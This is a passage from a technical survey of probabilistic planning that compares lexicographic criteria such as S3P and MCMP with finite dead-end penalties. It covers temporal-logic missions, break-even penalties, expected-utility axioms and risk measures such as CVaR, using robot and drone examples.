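CARL solved 1,264 of 1,290 test instances, against 808 for i-dual and its successor i²-dual, with 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each. It solved all 30 instances of one Exploding Blocksworld problem, none of which the older methods could solve. On average, it solved only 6.7 unconstrained problems for each constrained one. The older methods did better in some cases. For example, i-dual was ahead on problems with a single elevator, where CARL's usual search for the right penalty weights sometimes failed and it had to use a slower one. On a printing task, i²-dual was ahead when the limit on component failures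 was tight, because its estimates take the limits into account.

These tests also used finite penalties instead of MCMP, but the method could in principle handle the second MCMP program. Entering a dead end would have a cost of 1, and the expected value of this cost, which is the probability of failure, would be limited to 1 − P\*. The weight on this cost is then the dead-end penalty D. In the original three-state problem, repeating b costs 2.5 + 0.25D and taking c costs 1 + 0.5D. If D is below 6, the planner would choose c or give up, and fail too often. At 6, b and c tie, and only b meets the limit. CARL would find the penalty that users otherwise have to guess, though it would still need P\* from a first stage.

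## The same ordering in temporal-logic missions and robot planning

In all the criteria so far, the goal is a set of states. But in many robot missions, success also depends on where the robot has been, such as when it must visit two rooms in either order or fetch a key before trying a door. Researchers in formal verification write such missions in linear temporal logic (LTL), and a standard construction turns them into the problem of reaching a state.

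### From a mission to a goal state

LTL extends ordinary logic with operators for time. "F a" means that a is true at some point, and "a U b" means that a stays true until b becomes true. The mission to visit both the mail room and the lab is F mail ∧ F lab. This formula is co-safe, which means that every run that satisfies it does so within finitely many steps. "Never enter the fire exit" is not co-safe, because a later step could always violate it, but "stay out of the fire exit until you reach the lab" is.

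Every co-safe formula has a matching finite automaton that tracks how much of the mission is complete. The automaton changes state as new facts become true and never leaves its accepting state. For the two errands, it has four states: nothing done, mail done, lab done and both done.

The planner runs the automaton alongside the MDP. A state of the combined model, the product MDP, is a pair (s, q) of an MDP state and an automaton state. Let L(s′) be the facts that hold in s′, and δ(q, L(s′)) the automaton's next state when it observes them. The transition probabilities are

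T′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = T(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

Actions cost the same as before, and the goals are the pairs in which q is accepting. Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019) point out in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* that the highest probability of completing the mission equals the highest probability of reaching one of these pairs. S3P, MCMP and their algorithms therefore apply directly to the product.

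A stationary policy on the product can send the robot from the corridor to the mail room if no errand is done, and to the lab if the mail errand is done. No stationary policy on the original MDP can do this, because such a policy always takes the same action in the corridor. The product is a larger model, since the automaton has 2ⁿ states for n errands that can be done in any order.

### Two errands and two doors

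Suppose a robot starts 2 minutes from the mail room and 3 minutes from the lab, and the two rooms are 4 minutes apart. The mail room is open with probability 0.9 and the lab with probability 0.5. The robot can tell whether a room is open only when it reaches the door, and a closed door stays closed.

The mission succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in either order, so cost decides.

| Order | Minutes if both doors are open (S3P) | Expected minutes until success or the first closed door (MCMP) |
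| --- | --- | --- |
| Mail room first | 6 | 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 |
| Lab first | 7 | 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 |

S3P sends the robot to the mail room first. MCMP sends it to the lab first, because MCMP counts the cost of failed runs until they enter a dead end, and a closed lab ends the mission early.

When the robot reaches a closed door, the mission is lost, and every further action is equally good under both criteria, including standing still, but most people would want the robot to do the other errand.

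### Progress as a middle level

*Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2015) adds a third objective for this case. Its planner first maximizes the probability of completing the mission, then maximizes expected progress toward completing it, and finally minimizes expected cost.

They measure progress on the automaton. In the 2019 version, if k of the 2ⁿ possible truth assignments to n basic facts trigger a transition, its difficulty is log₂(2ⁿ/k). An automaton state's distance from acceptance is the least total difficulty of any path from that state to acceptance. A transition earns progress equal to the distance it removes, but only if the automaton can't return to the state it left, so a robot can't accumulate progress by repeating the same transitions.

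The two errands give four combinations of facts. With the mail done, the two combinations that include the lab complete the mission, so the distance is log₂(4/2) = 1. With nothing done, only the combination that includes both errands completes it, so the distance is log₂ 4 = 2. Completing each errand therefore reduces the distance by 1.

A robot that always tries both doors has an expected progress of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. If it stops at the first closed door, its expected progress is 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35 starting with the mail room and 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 starting with the lab. The middle level therefore makes it try both. This takes 6 minutes if it starts with the mail room and 7 if it starts with the lab, so it goes to the mail room first. Adding progress changes both the robot's first move under MCMP and its behavior after a failure.

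Measuring distance on the automaton works because the automaton does not include doors. Even after the robot has found the lab closed, "nothing done" is still 2 away from acceptance, and doing the mail errand reduces the distance to 1. Measuring distance on the product would not work, because by then no path in it leads to a goal and every remaining state is infinitely far away.

But this also means progress can be worthless. Suppose a robot must pick up a parcel and then deliver it, but learns on the way to the parcel that the delivery address is inaccessible. Picking up the parcel still advances the automaton, and progress ranks above cost, so the robot will fetch the parcel however long that takes, even though it can never deliver it.

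The third level counts cost until no more progress is possible, including on runs that fail. If the mission is just to reach one place, the only progress is arriving there, so the middle level has no effect and the third is exactly the MCMP cost. This formulation appeared two years before the MCMP paper.

Maximizing the probability of completing a mission can reduce expected progress. Suppose a mission has three errands. One plan completes two for certain but rules out the third, while another completes all three with probability 0.1 and otherwise none. The expected progress is 2 errands for the first plan and 0.3 for the second, but the planner chooses the second because only it can complete the mission. Lacerda and colleagues note that a designer can rank progress above probability instead.

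### Tests in an office

The 2015 paper tests the ordering on a simulated office with six rooms. The robot must visit three places behind doors, each open with probability 0.9, and avoid a spot in front of a fire exit until it has visited all three. The most direct route includes a passage from which the robot ends up at the fire exit with probability 0.2.

The best policy takes a detour around this passage and completes the mission with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Using the passage once while visits remain would reduce this to about 0.58. When the robot finds a door closed, it goes to the nearest place it has not yet visited. The expected time is 11.8 minutes overall, 13.8 for successful runs and 6.42 for failed ones. Failed runs are shorter because a robot that can't enter a room has less distance to cover.

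The planner needed three optimizations, each constrained to preserve the earlier results. Finding the best probability took about a second, the best progress 305 seconds and the lowest cost 227 seconds, on a product with only 21,222 states. Lacerda and colleagues considered this too slow. A follow-up by Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, *Nested Value Iteration for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, proposed a single value iteration that updates all three values together. It compares actions by probability, then breaks ties by progress and any remaining ties by cost.

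The 2019 paper adds a way to build the MDP from a robot's own experience. For a given time of day, the model gives the probability of getting through each passage and the expected time needed, so a corridor near the staff kitchen can be riskier at lunchtime. In the STRANDS project, which put service robots in everyday environments, robots used this kind of model for more than eight months in total. This is good evidence that the method is practical, but it does not show how much the ordering contributed.

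### When filtering actions is enough

GPCI and IVI first discard every action that lowers the best attainable probability of success, then optimize cost over the remaining actions. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues show that this filtering is sufficient by itself only for some first objectives.

If the first objective is to stay safe, meaning never to enter a set of bad states, the filter is exact, because every policy that uses only the remaining actions has the highest possible probability of staying safe. In states where no policy can guarantee safety, every policy has some chance of entering a bad state within a limited number of steps, so a run can't stay among those states forever. It ends up either in a bad state or in a region where the remaining actions always keep it safe. The planner can then maximize a second objective, such as average reward per step on safe runs, without checking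 safety again.

If the first objective is to reach a target, the filter fails to remove policies that wait forever, as in GPCI. Minimizing the expected number of steps, with the probabilities rescaled as in IVI, excludes these policies. The proof covers policies that randomize or use the whole history of a run, whereas S3P covers only stationary ones.

The method extends to three levels. A planner could filter once for safety and again for reaching the target, then minimize time.

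In the Frozen Lake test by Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, a robot crosses slippery ice to a target and may slide sideways into a hole. On one grid, their policy and the one from the model checker Storm had the same probability of reaching the target, but successful runs took about 345 steps on average with Storm's policy and 34 with theirs. Storm's policy kept the robot circling in a safe area until it happened to slip out.

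They then generated 100 random layouts. Storm's policy took at least twice as many steps on nine layouts in ten, at least ten times as many on 69%, and at least 1,000 times as many on 23%. In one layout, where the goal probability was 0.91, Storm's policy averaged about 149,000 steps and the other policy averaged 13. Policies can therefore differ greatly in steps even when they have exactly the same probability of reaching the goal. These figures don't show that Storm is a poor planner, because it was not minimizing steps.

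### Putting the worst step before the total

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) rank two kinds of cost lexicographically, considering only policies that are certain to complete a temporal-logic mission. They first minimize the expected cost of the worst single step in a run, then the expected total cost. The worst-step cost is for hazards such as a gap so narrow that one bad passage ruins the run.

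The ordinary Bellman equation does not work for minimizing the expected cost of the worst step, because the best action can depend on what has already happened. Suppose a robot can take either a step that costs 50 or one that costs 10 or 80 with equal probability. If it has incurred no costs so far, the second option is better, with an expected worst step of 45. If it has already taken a step that cost 60, the first option is better, because it leaves the worst step at 60, while the second raises it to (60 + 80)/2 = 70 on average. Zhang and colleagues therefore include the highest step cost so far in the state.

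A second difficulty is that a robot can cycle without raising its worst cost. After a step that costs 30, for example, any number of further steps costing 30 or less will not raise it. If the only way to the goal is through a gateway that costs 90, the calculation selects circling forever over reaching the goal.

In Frozen Lake, circling only ties with the best policy on the first criterion, so counting steps as the second criterion rules it out. Here circling is strictly the best policy on the first criterion, so the second can't rule it out. Zhang and colleagues instead limit the number of steps and add a large penalty if the robot hasn't finished within that limit.

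In the paper's grid world, one gateway between the two halves costs 90, the other costs 30, and all other cells cost 20. With a limit of 200 steps and a penalty of 1,000,000, the robot went through the gateway that costs 30. It did so again when it had to visit several places in order and avoid an obstacle. This is weak evidence because the paper shows only one run per task.

The fix also brings back the finite penalty for failure. Because the robot may slip at every step, no policy is certain to finish within 200 steps. The first level therefore now combines the worst step with the risk of running out of time. An extra 0.006% risk of missing the limit adds 60 to the expected penalty, as much as the difference between the gateways.

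### How much disturbance breaks a policy

Grover and colleagues use a similar ordering from the point of view of an opponent, such as wind disturbing a drone. A policy's breaking point is the smallest number of disturbances that lowers its chance of success to or below a required level.

The opponent's first priority is to make the policy fail, and its second is to use few disturbances. Each disturbance costs 1 and leaving the drone alone costs nothing, so the cost stops growing once the opponent stops interfering. Grover and colleagues describe their setting as "quite similar to MCMP", but their opponent only needs to make the probability of failure high enough, rather than maximize it. Suppose one disturbance raises that probability to the required 0.6, and another 50 would raise it to 0.61. An MCMP opponent would use all 51, while theirs stops after one.

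The number of disturbances can mean an average or a worst case. In one of the paper's examples, a policy must reach its target with a probability above 0.4. One disturbance cannot break the policy but two can, so the worst-case breaking point is 2. But an opponent can break it with an average of 1.1 disturbances by always disturbing the first decision and occasionally disturbing the next.

Sometimes no finite number of disturbances can stop the drone from arriving, because the wind would have to keep pushing it forever. Grover and colleagues then measure how often the disturbances must occur. For a given stationary policy, they can compute the average versions of both measures in polynomial time. Finding the policy that is hardest to break is a game between the drone and the wind. In their opening example, a drone can fly close to some trees or farther away from them. Both routes lead to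 the target without wind, but only the route farther from the trees still does after a gust pushes the drone off course.

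## Whether a tiny gain in success probability can justify any cost

Under strict priority, a tiny gain in success probability can justify any cost. A planner that uses S3P or MCMP chooses a Max-Prob policy even if another policy costs almost nothing and has a success probability only one in a billion lower. How objectionable this is depends on the size of the gain, the extra cost and how bad failure would be.

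Suppose a factory can give a job to a robot, which succeeds with probability 0.90 and costs $100, or to a worker, who succeeds with probability 0.95 and costs $500. Both criteria choose the worker, and the $400 difference does not affect the choice.

### The price of one more success

Over 100 jobs, the worker costs $40,000 more than the robot and completes about five more jobs, so each additional success costs about $8,000. The worker is the better choice if a failed job means losing a $20,000 contract, but not if it means losing a $2,000 order.

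A dead-end penalty D leads to the same figure. With the penalty included, the expected costs are

robot: 100 + 0.10 × D

worker: 500 + 0.05 × D

At D = $8,000, both come to $900. This is the break-even penalty, at which a safer, dearer policy and a riskier, cheaper one have equal expected cost. If the safer policy has goal probability P₁ and expected cost c₁, and the riskier one has P₂ and c₂, the break-even penalty is

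(c₁ − c₂) / (P₁ − P₂)

or the extra cost divided by the extra probability.

This assumes the factory pays whether or not the job succeeds. If it pays only for successful jobs, the expected payments are 0.90 × $100 = $90 for the robot and 0.95 × $500 = $475 for the worker. The break-even penalty is then $385 / 0.05 = $7,700.

Now suppose that the worker is less reliable but still costs $500.

| Worker's goal probability | Gain over the robot | Break-even penalty if the factory always pays | Break-even penalty if it pays only on success |
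| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | $8,000 | $7,700 |
| 0.91 | 0.01 | $40,000 | $36,500 |
| 0.901 | 0.001 | $400,000 | $360,500 |
| 0.900001 | 0.000001 | $400 million | about $360 million |

The extra cost hardly changes from row to row while the gain approaches zero, so the break-even penalty grows without limit. Under the lexicographic order, the worker ranks first in all four rows. If the worker's goal probability were exactly 0.90, the two would tie on probability and the robot would rank first because it costs less.

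### A million steps for one chance in a million

Safe but slow policies can produce even more extreme cases. Suppose a robot has two actions in its initial state, each costing 1. "Go" leads to the goal with probability 0.999999 and to a dead end otherwise. "Retry" leads to the goal with probability 0.000001 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is.

A robot that always retries never enters the dead end, and it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. Its expected cost J satisfies J = 1 + 0.999999 × J, so J is 1,000,000. Under the lexicographic order, this policy ranks above the one that almost always succeeds in a single step.

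If each step takes a second, the robot needs 11 or 12 days on average, and about one run in 20 takes five weeks or more. Retrying breaks even when the penalty for failure is 999,999 / 0.000001, or about a trillion steps. It is therefore worthwhile only if a failure is at least as bad as waiting about 32,000 years.

The robot also never switches to "go". Even after ten million failed attempts, it is in the same state as at the start, so the comparison between the two actions is the same. A policy that retried ten million times and then chose "go" would fail in fewer than one run in 20 billion, but it would still rank below a policy that never fails.

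The planner prefers "retry" as long as each attempt has any chance of success, even one in a billion, which would require a billion attempts on average. If the chance is exactly zero, the probability of reaching the goal by retrying drops from 1 to 0, and the planner chooses "go" immediately. The choice therefore depends on whether the chance is zero or just very small, and the robot cannot determine this from any number of failed attempts.

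### Freire and Delgado's objection

In *GUBS*, Freire and Delgado (2017) argue that a planner should accept a small increase in risk if it greatly reduces the expected cost. Their example is a person who wants to cross a river. The person can walk 10,000 meters upstream to a bridge and be certain of getting across, or walk any shorter distance upstream and swim. Each stroke moves the swimmer closer to the other side with probability 0.8. Otherwise, the current carries the swimmer one position toward a waterfall, and anyone who reaches the waterfall drowns.

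Walking farther before swimming reduces the risk of drowning but never removes it, so a lexicographic planner always chooses the bridge. Suppose the crossing takes ten successful strokes and the person enters the water 20 meters above the waterfall. The swimmer drowns only if 20 strokes fail before ten succeed, and the probability of that is about 1 in 63 million. If each meter walked and each stroke costs 1, this plan costs 32.5 on average, compared with at least 10,000 for the bridge. The penalty for drowning would have to exceed 600 billion for the two plans to have the same expected cost.

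Freire and Delgado also state the objection as a theorem. For any cost L, however large, and any probability δ, however small, there is a problem in which the lexicographic order prefers one policy to another even though it costs over L more and raises the probability of success by less than δ. The proof uses one state with two actions. One action always reaches the goal and costs more than L + 1, and the other costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability between 1 − δ and 1.

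Two further theorems show how a large penalty differs from strict priority. One shows that a large enough D makes the safer of two policies cheaper, and its proof gives a sufficient value, the safer policy's cost divided by the gain in probability. In the factory, this is 500 / 0.05 = $10,000, slightly above the actual break-even penalty. The other shows that for any fixed D, there is a problem in which the less safe policy has the lower expected cost. With a penalty of $10,000, the worker has the lower expected cost in the first row of the table, and the robot does in the other three.

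The first theorem shows that extreme cases are possible, but not that they are common. Roche and colleagues cite it for the stronger claim that planners with strict priority often discard efficient policies for negligible gains in safety, but benchmark experiments by Kolobov and colleagues suggest otherwise. On all 21 of their problems, the policy that was optimal with a penalty of 500 was also optimal under the lexicographic order. So no other policy had a break-even penalty above 500, which means that strict priority never added more than 500 units of cost per additional success. However, the problems came from planning competitions, whose domains Teichteil-Königsbuch had found too simple to distinguish the criteria.

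*Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta e algoritmo de busca* (Crispino, 2023), a master's dissertation at the University of São Paulo, gives examples that suggest the problem is common in everyday life. A traveler who only maximizes the chance of catching a flight may leave for the airport days early. A student who believes that every hour of study improves the chance of passing an exam will study in every free hour. An engineer trying to prevent an accident will spend all the available time on maintenance. In each case, more effort slightly raises the chance of success, so a person who puts success strictly before cost never has a reason to stop.

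Suppose that each hour the traveler allows for the trip halves the risk of missing the flight, and that an hour is worth $20. The first hour reduces the risk from 1 to 1/2, so it is worth allowing only if missing the flight costs at least 20 / 0.5 = $40. This break-even penalty doubles with each further hour, to $320 for the fourth, $640 for the fifth and about $21 million for the twentieth. A traveler who would lose $500 by missing the flight should therefore allow four hours, but a lexicographic planner would use all the time available because each hour still reduces the risk.

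### How much success a criterion can give up

Crispino also asks how much goal probability a criterion might sacrifice to save cost. A criterion has alpha-strong priority if, in every problem, a policy that ranks at least as high as another has at least a fraction α of its goal probability:

if π ranks at least as high as π′, then P(π) / P(π′) ≥ α

Here α is between 0 and 1, and P(π′) must be positive. In the factory, the ratio of the robot's goal probability to the worker's is 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.947, so a criterion with 0.95-strong priority can never choose the robot, while one with 0.9-strong priority may choose it if the saving is large enough.

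Max-Prob planning and all the lexicographic criteria are 1-strong, since they never rank a policy above one with a higher goal probability. Finite penalties and discounting are only 0-strong. For any one problem, a high enough penalty D or discount factor γ ensures whatever ratio the user wants, but no value ensures a ratio above zero in every problem.

Crispino proves that a planner that can always give up at a cost of D may choose certain failure over a chance of success. In the example, one action costs 1 and leads to a dead end where every step also costs 1. The other costs L and has some chance of reaching the goal. If D is 100 and L is at least 100, the planner values both actions at a cost of exactly 100, so it may choose the first. A discounting planner may even strictly prefer to fail, for example by idling forever when a single step to the goal costs slightly more than the discounted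 total cost of idling.

In a summary of the dissertation, Crispino, Freire and Delgado call this property undesirable. It usually is undesirable with discounting, because people seldom choose γ to express the goal's value. A finite penalty is easier to defend. If completing a job is worth $10,000 to the factory and every way of doing it costs $50,000, the factory should turn the job down, even though this reduces its chance of success to zero. Under a criterion that is alpha-strong for some α above zero, the factory could never turn the job down if any policy had a chance of success.

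The definition uses the ratio of success probabilities, so it can hide large differences in the risk of failure. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.99 has more than 98% of the goal probability of one that succeeds with probability 0.999999, but it fails 10,000 times as often. For an airline, a guarantee of 0.98-strong priority would be worth very little. When success is unlikely, even a small absolute loss can violate the guarantee. Going from 0.002 to 0.001 halves the goal probability but causes only one additional failure in 1,000 runs.

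### The axiom that strict priority violates

Freire and Delgado base their alternative, a utility-based criterion, on expected utility theory. This raises the question of whether strict priority is irrational by that theory's standards. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the theory's four axioms, which apply to preferences between lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes. Every policy is a lottery because it gives each possible run some probability.

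- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if p is better than q, and q is better than r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

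Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, such that the preferred lottery is the one with the higher expected utility.

The lexicographic order is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the factory goes ahead with the job or cancels it, and canceling counts as a failure that costs nothing. The robot now succeeds with probability 0.45 at an expected cost of $50, and the worker with probability 0.475 at an expected cost of $250. The worker still ranks first. Mixing both options with the same chance of cancellation shrinks their differences in probability and cost by the same factor, so neither difference changes sign and any tie remains.

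This argument applies directly to MCMP if the expected costs are finite. S3P also satisfies independence, even though it averages cost over successful runs only, and this average K for a mixture of policies is generally not the weighted average of their K values. S3P compares K only between policies with the same goal probability P, so comparing K is equivalent to comparing P · K, which for a mixture is the weighted average of the policies' values.

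Ranking plans by success probability first and cost second violates the continuity axiom. Under this ranking, success at a cost of $100 is better than success at a cost of $500, which is better than failure. Continuity then requires some probability m such that a lottery with success at $100 with probability m, and failure otherwise, is exactly as good as certain success at $500. But the lottery is worse if m is below 1, because it might fail, and better if m is 1, because it costs less, so no such m exists.

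With a finite penalty there is such a value. For D = $10,000, the two options are equally good when 100 + (1 − m) × 10,000 = 500, so m is 0.96. Shakerinava and colleagues give the same proof for any outcome so bad that every reduction in its probability matters, however small. One of their practical examples of a lexicographic objective puts reaching a goal first and minimizing time second.

### Utilities with more than one number

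Without continuity, a single utility is no longer enough. *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998) shows that a planner that maximizes expected utility and always prefers the plan with the higher goal probability must assign one utility to every success and a lower one to every failure. Suppose instead that a cheap success has a utility of 10, an expensive one 9 and a failure 0. A plan that achieves the cheap success with probability 0.95 has an expected utility of 9.5, so the planner prefers it to an expensive plan that always succeeds, which has a utility of 9. Any difference in utility between successes causes a reversal like this for some pair of plans. The planner can therefore always prefer the higher goal probability only if it ignores cost, even when two plans are equally likely to succeed.

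Assigning the scores to whole policies instead of outcomes doesn't help either. Suppose that for every goal probability between 0 and 1 there is a policy that costs 1 and another that costs 2. For each probability, the cheaper policy must have the higher score, so there is an interval between the two scores. The intervals for different probabilities can't overlap, because any increase in probability outweighs the difference in cost. Each interval contains a rational number, so there would have to be at least as many rationals as probabilities between 0 and 1. This is impossible because the rationals can be put in a list that the probabilities are too numerous to fit. The argument requires infinitely many goal probabilities, so suitable scores do exist for a problem with finitely many policies. This is why a large enough D is sufficient to find a Max-Prob policy in any one problem.

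Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, each outcome has a list of utilities instead of a single number, and the agent compares the expected values in lexicographic order. For MCMP, a success at cost C has the utilities (1, −C), and a failure at cost C has (0, −C). The worker's expected utilities are then (0.95, −500), and the robot's are (0.90, −100). S3P differs only in that every failure has the utilities (0, 0).

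Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, describe an investor with preferences of the same form, who first minimizes the probability of ruin and then maximizes expected wealth. They note that with n possible outcomes, at most n − 1 levels are necessary. Adding any multiple of the first utility to the second leaves the preference order unchanged, so a recovery charge that is the same for every failure has no effect on an MCMP policy.

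Someone who follows strict priority can therefore rank all policies without contradicting themselves, and violates only the continuity axiom. Blume and colleagues mention the view that theorists assume continuity more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way. Continuity is the assumption that a small enough risk of failure is worth taking to save cost, so pointing out that strict priority violates it adds little to Freire and Delgado's objection. Whether to accept continuity depends on what one thinks of cases like the river and the million retries.

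### When exact ties decide everything

Some policies have exactly the same goal probability because of the structure of the problem. Two policies that are certain to succeed tie at 1, and a robot that has to get through two doors has the same chance of success in either order. But if the probabilities come from measurements, two different routes will almost never have exactly the same chance of success.

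Suppose a robot has tried each of two routes 1,000 times, with 950 successes on the first and 951 on the second. A planner that maximizes success first and takes these frequencies as the true probabilities chooses the second route, whatever it costs. Yet each estimate has a standard error of about 0.007, seven times the difference between them. To distinguish a true probability of 0.9500 from one of 0.9501 at two standard errors, the robot would have to try each route about 38 million times. With a finite penalty D, such errors do little harm. If D is 10,000, an error of 0.001 in a goal probability changes the expected cost by 10, which can change the choice only if the routes' expected costs are within 10 of each other.

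Rounding can make two actions that are equally likely to succeed appear unequal, even when the model is exactly right. In the arithmetic that most computers use, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ higher than 0.3. Suppose one action leads to either of two goal states, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, and another leads to a single goal state with probability 0.3. An exact comparison of the computed values ranks the first action higher. Even if the first costs a million and the second costs 1, the planner takes the first, because it discards the second before comparing costs. The stopping test of Freire and colleagues, which requires every discarded action to be strictly worse, does not catch this error, since the discarded action's computed probability is strictly lower.

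Planners can treat very small differences as ties, but then the priority is no longer strict. In the retry example, value iteration starting from 0 gives the initial state a goal probability of 0.999999 after one sweep, from "go". In the second sweep, the probability for "retry" is higher by only 10⁻¹². A planner that ignores differences below 10⁻⁹ would keep both actions and choose "go" for its lower cost. Most people would prefer this result, but it comes from a tolerance meant for numerical error, not from the criterion.

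A tolerance can also make preferences go round in a circle. Suppose the planner ignores differences in goal probability below 0.001 and has three policies:

| Policy | Goal probability | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9000 | 1 |
| B | 0.9008 | 2 |
| C | 0.9016 | 3 |

A beats B because they count as equally safe and A costs less. B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A, because their success probabilities differ by 0.0016, which is too much for them to count as equally safe. If the planner instead compares every policy only with the safest one, it avoids this cycle and chooses B. But if C then became unavailable, the planner would switch from B to A, even though it had not chosen C.

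### The case for strict priority

The most intuitive defense is that some failures are too terrible to trade against money or time. Kolobov and colleagues' examples of the airplane and the Everest climb involve such failures. But people accept small risks of death for modest benefits. Most would probably swim across the river at a risk of 1 in 63 million instead of walking 10,000 meters to the bridge. The climbers also accept a risk of death by setting out, and they would stay at home if avoiding death had strict priority for them.

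Even so, giving success probability strict priority over cost can be a good approximation when costs are limited and differences in risk are not too small. Suppose a hospital robot's routes differ by at most ten minutes, and it can fail only by injuring a patient. If the safest route is safer than any other by at least 1 in 100,000, choosing it takes at most a million extra minutes per injury avoided, or about two years of the robot's time. Anyone who considers an injury worse than that would choose the same route as the lexicographic planner. Each of the extreme examples fails to meet one of these two conditions.

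Another defense of leaving out the penalty is that nobody knows a general way to set one. Kolobov and colleagues gave this reason, and Freire and Delgado's theorems confirm that no single value suits every problem. Not needing a penalty is an advantage when a planner has to handle many different tasks without supervision. It matters less for a single decision, because the user often doesn't need an exact penalty. The factory's manager only has to judge whether a failed job costs more or less than $8,000, and the judgment is even easier if the break-even penalty is $400 million. Leaving out the penalty also doesn't avoid putting a value on failure, since the planner then acts as if failure cost more than every break-even penalty in the problem.

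Finally, S3P and MCMP agree with the standard theory wherever that theory applies, which weakens Freire and Delgado's objection as an argument against lexicographic criteria in particular. One option is certain to succeed in the river problem, the proof of their first theorem and the retry example. If every step in a dead end costs something, the other options have infinite expected cost, so an ordinary SSP planner would also choose to walk to the bridge and to retry a million times. Anyone who rejects these choices therefore has to reject the standard criterion too.

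But the standard criterion makes these choices only because it adds a cost for every step in a dead end, forever. If the robot in the retry example instead incurred a one-time cost of 1,000 for entering the dead end, "go" would have an expected cost of 1 + 0.000001 × 1,000 = 1.001, and an ordinary planner would choose it instead of a million retries. The agreement between the two theories therefore depends on the assumption that failure is infinitely costly, which Freire and Delgado dispute.

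## Risks and harms that the ordering does not see

In the name "stochastic safest and shortest path", "safest" means most likely to reach the goal, not least likely to hurt anyone or break anything, as it would in ordinary speech. Grover and colleagues treat reaching the goal and staying out of bad states as two separate requirements. A robot that stays in its dock is safe in the ordinary sense but never reaches the goal, while a robot that injures someone on its way to deliver a parcel still reaches it.

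S3P and MCMP put reaching the goal first and don't account for safety separately. They can therefore rank policies in ways that most people would reject, even people who agree that success should come before cost.

### A crash and a harmless stop count the same

In a constructed example, a delivery drone has two policies that cost the same. The fast policy delivers the parcel with probability 0.901 and otherwise crashes into the street. The careful policy delivers it with probability 0.900 and otherwise lands in an empty field. Both criteria choose the fast policy. Over 1,000 flights, the fast policy makes one more delivery but replaces 100 harmless landings with 99 crashes.

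Anyone who considers a crash even 2% worse than a landing in the field should choose the careful policy. A single finite penalty D does not help, because it is the same for both kinds of failure. The expected penalty is 0.099 × D for the fast policy and 0.100 × D for the careful one, so the fast policy is better for every D.

In *Utility-Based Planning*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) justify maximizing the goal probability under certain conditions. One condition is that every failure has the same value, which isn't true of the drone's delivery because some failures are worse than others.

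A dead end is a state from which the goal cannot be reached. Otsubo introduces dead ends to represent catastrophic events, and the airplane crash described by Kolobov and colleagues is one. But the closed laboratory door in the two-errand mission is also a dead end, even though it is not a catastrophe.

### After a failure, all actions tie

In another constructed case, the drone's cargo hatch jams in flight, so the drone can no longer deliver the parcel. It can land in the field, fly back to the depot, or circle above a crowd until its battery runs out.

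Teichteil-Königsbuch sets the goal-cost to 0 by convention wherever the goal is unreachable, so S3P ranks the three actions equally. MCMP also ranks them equally, because it stops counting cost when the hatch jams. The drone's behavior may then depend on the order in which the program lists the actions. IVI and SHS remove dead ends before their second stage, so that stage assigns them no action. With a finite penalty D, the planner incurs D and gives up, but the model does not specify what the drone does then.

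Discounting has an advantage here because it keeps counting costs after a failure. If circling above a crowd has a higher cost than landing, the planner lands. The S3P paper criticized discounting for including these costs.

An engineer could add a second planner that takes over after a failure, with a goal such as landing away from people. The progress level that Lacerda and colleagues added works somewhat like this for unfinished errands, though it doesn't measure harm. But the second planner can't influence where the drone fails, so the first may still choose a route where the hatch tends to jam above a stadium instead of one where it tends to jam above fields.

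MCMP can account for this difference if the modeler assigns it a cost in advance, as with a recovery cost, but only when comparing policies with exactly the same goal probability.

### Rare, very large costs

Both criteria compare average costs. In a constructed example, a hospital robot can carry a blood sample along a corridor, which always takes 30 minutes, or use an elevator. The elevator trip takes 20 minutes in 99% of runs and 1,000 minutes in the other 1%, when the elevator gets stuck. Its average is 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 29.8 minutes. Both routes are certain to succeed, so the planner takes the elevator to save an average of 12 seconds.

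Minimizing expected cost may be reasonable for a robot that makes thousands of routine trips. But Koenig and Simmons point out that it assumes a neutral attitude to risk, which people usually don't have toward plans they carry out only once. They also give the example of a robot competition where only first place matters, so a robot slightly slower than its rivals should take chances.

A common measure for cautious planning is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction t of runs. With t = 5%, the elevator's worst runs consist of the 1% that get stuck and another 4% that take 20 minutes. Their average is

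(0.01 × 1,000 + 0.04 × 20) / 0.05 = 216 minutes

compared with 30 minutes for the corridor. With t = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary expected cost, and as t approaches zero, it approaches the worst case.

The related value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest cost that a run exceeds with probability at most t. The elevator's VaR at 5% is 20 minutes, which makes the elevator look better than the corridor. The VaR would still be 20 minutes if the elevator got stuck for a year. The worst-step cost used by Zhang and colleagues can also hide rare events, because it is an average over runs. A 1% chance of a step that costs 1,000 adds at most 10 to the average.

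### Computing conditional value-at-risk

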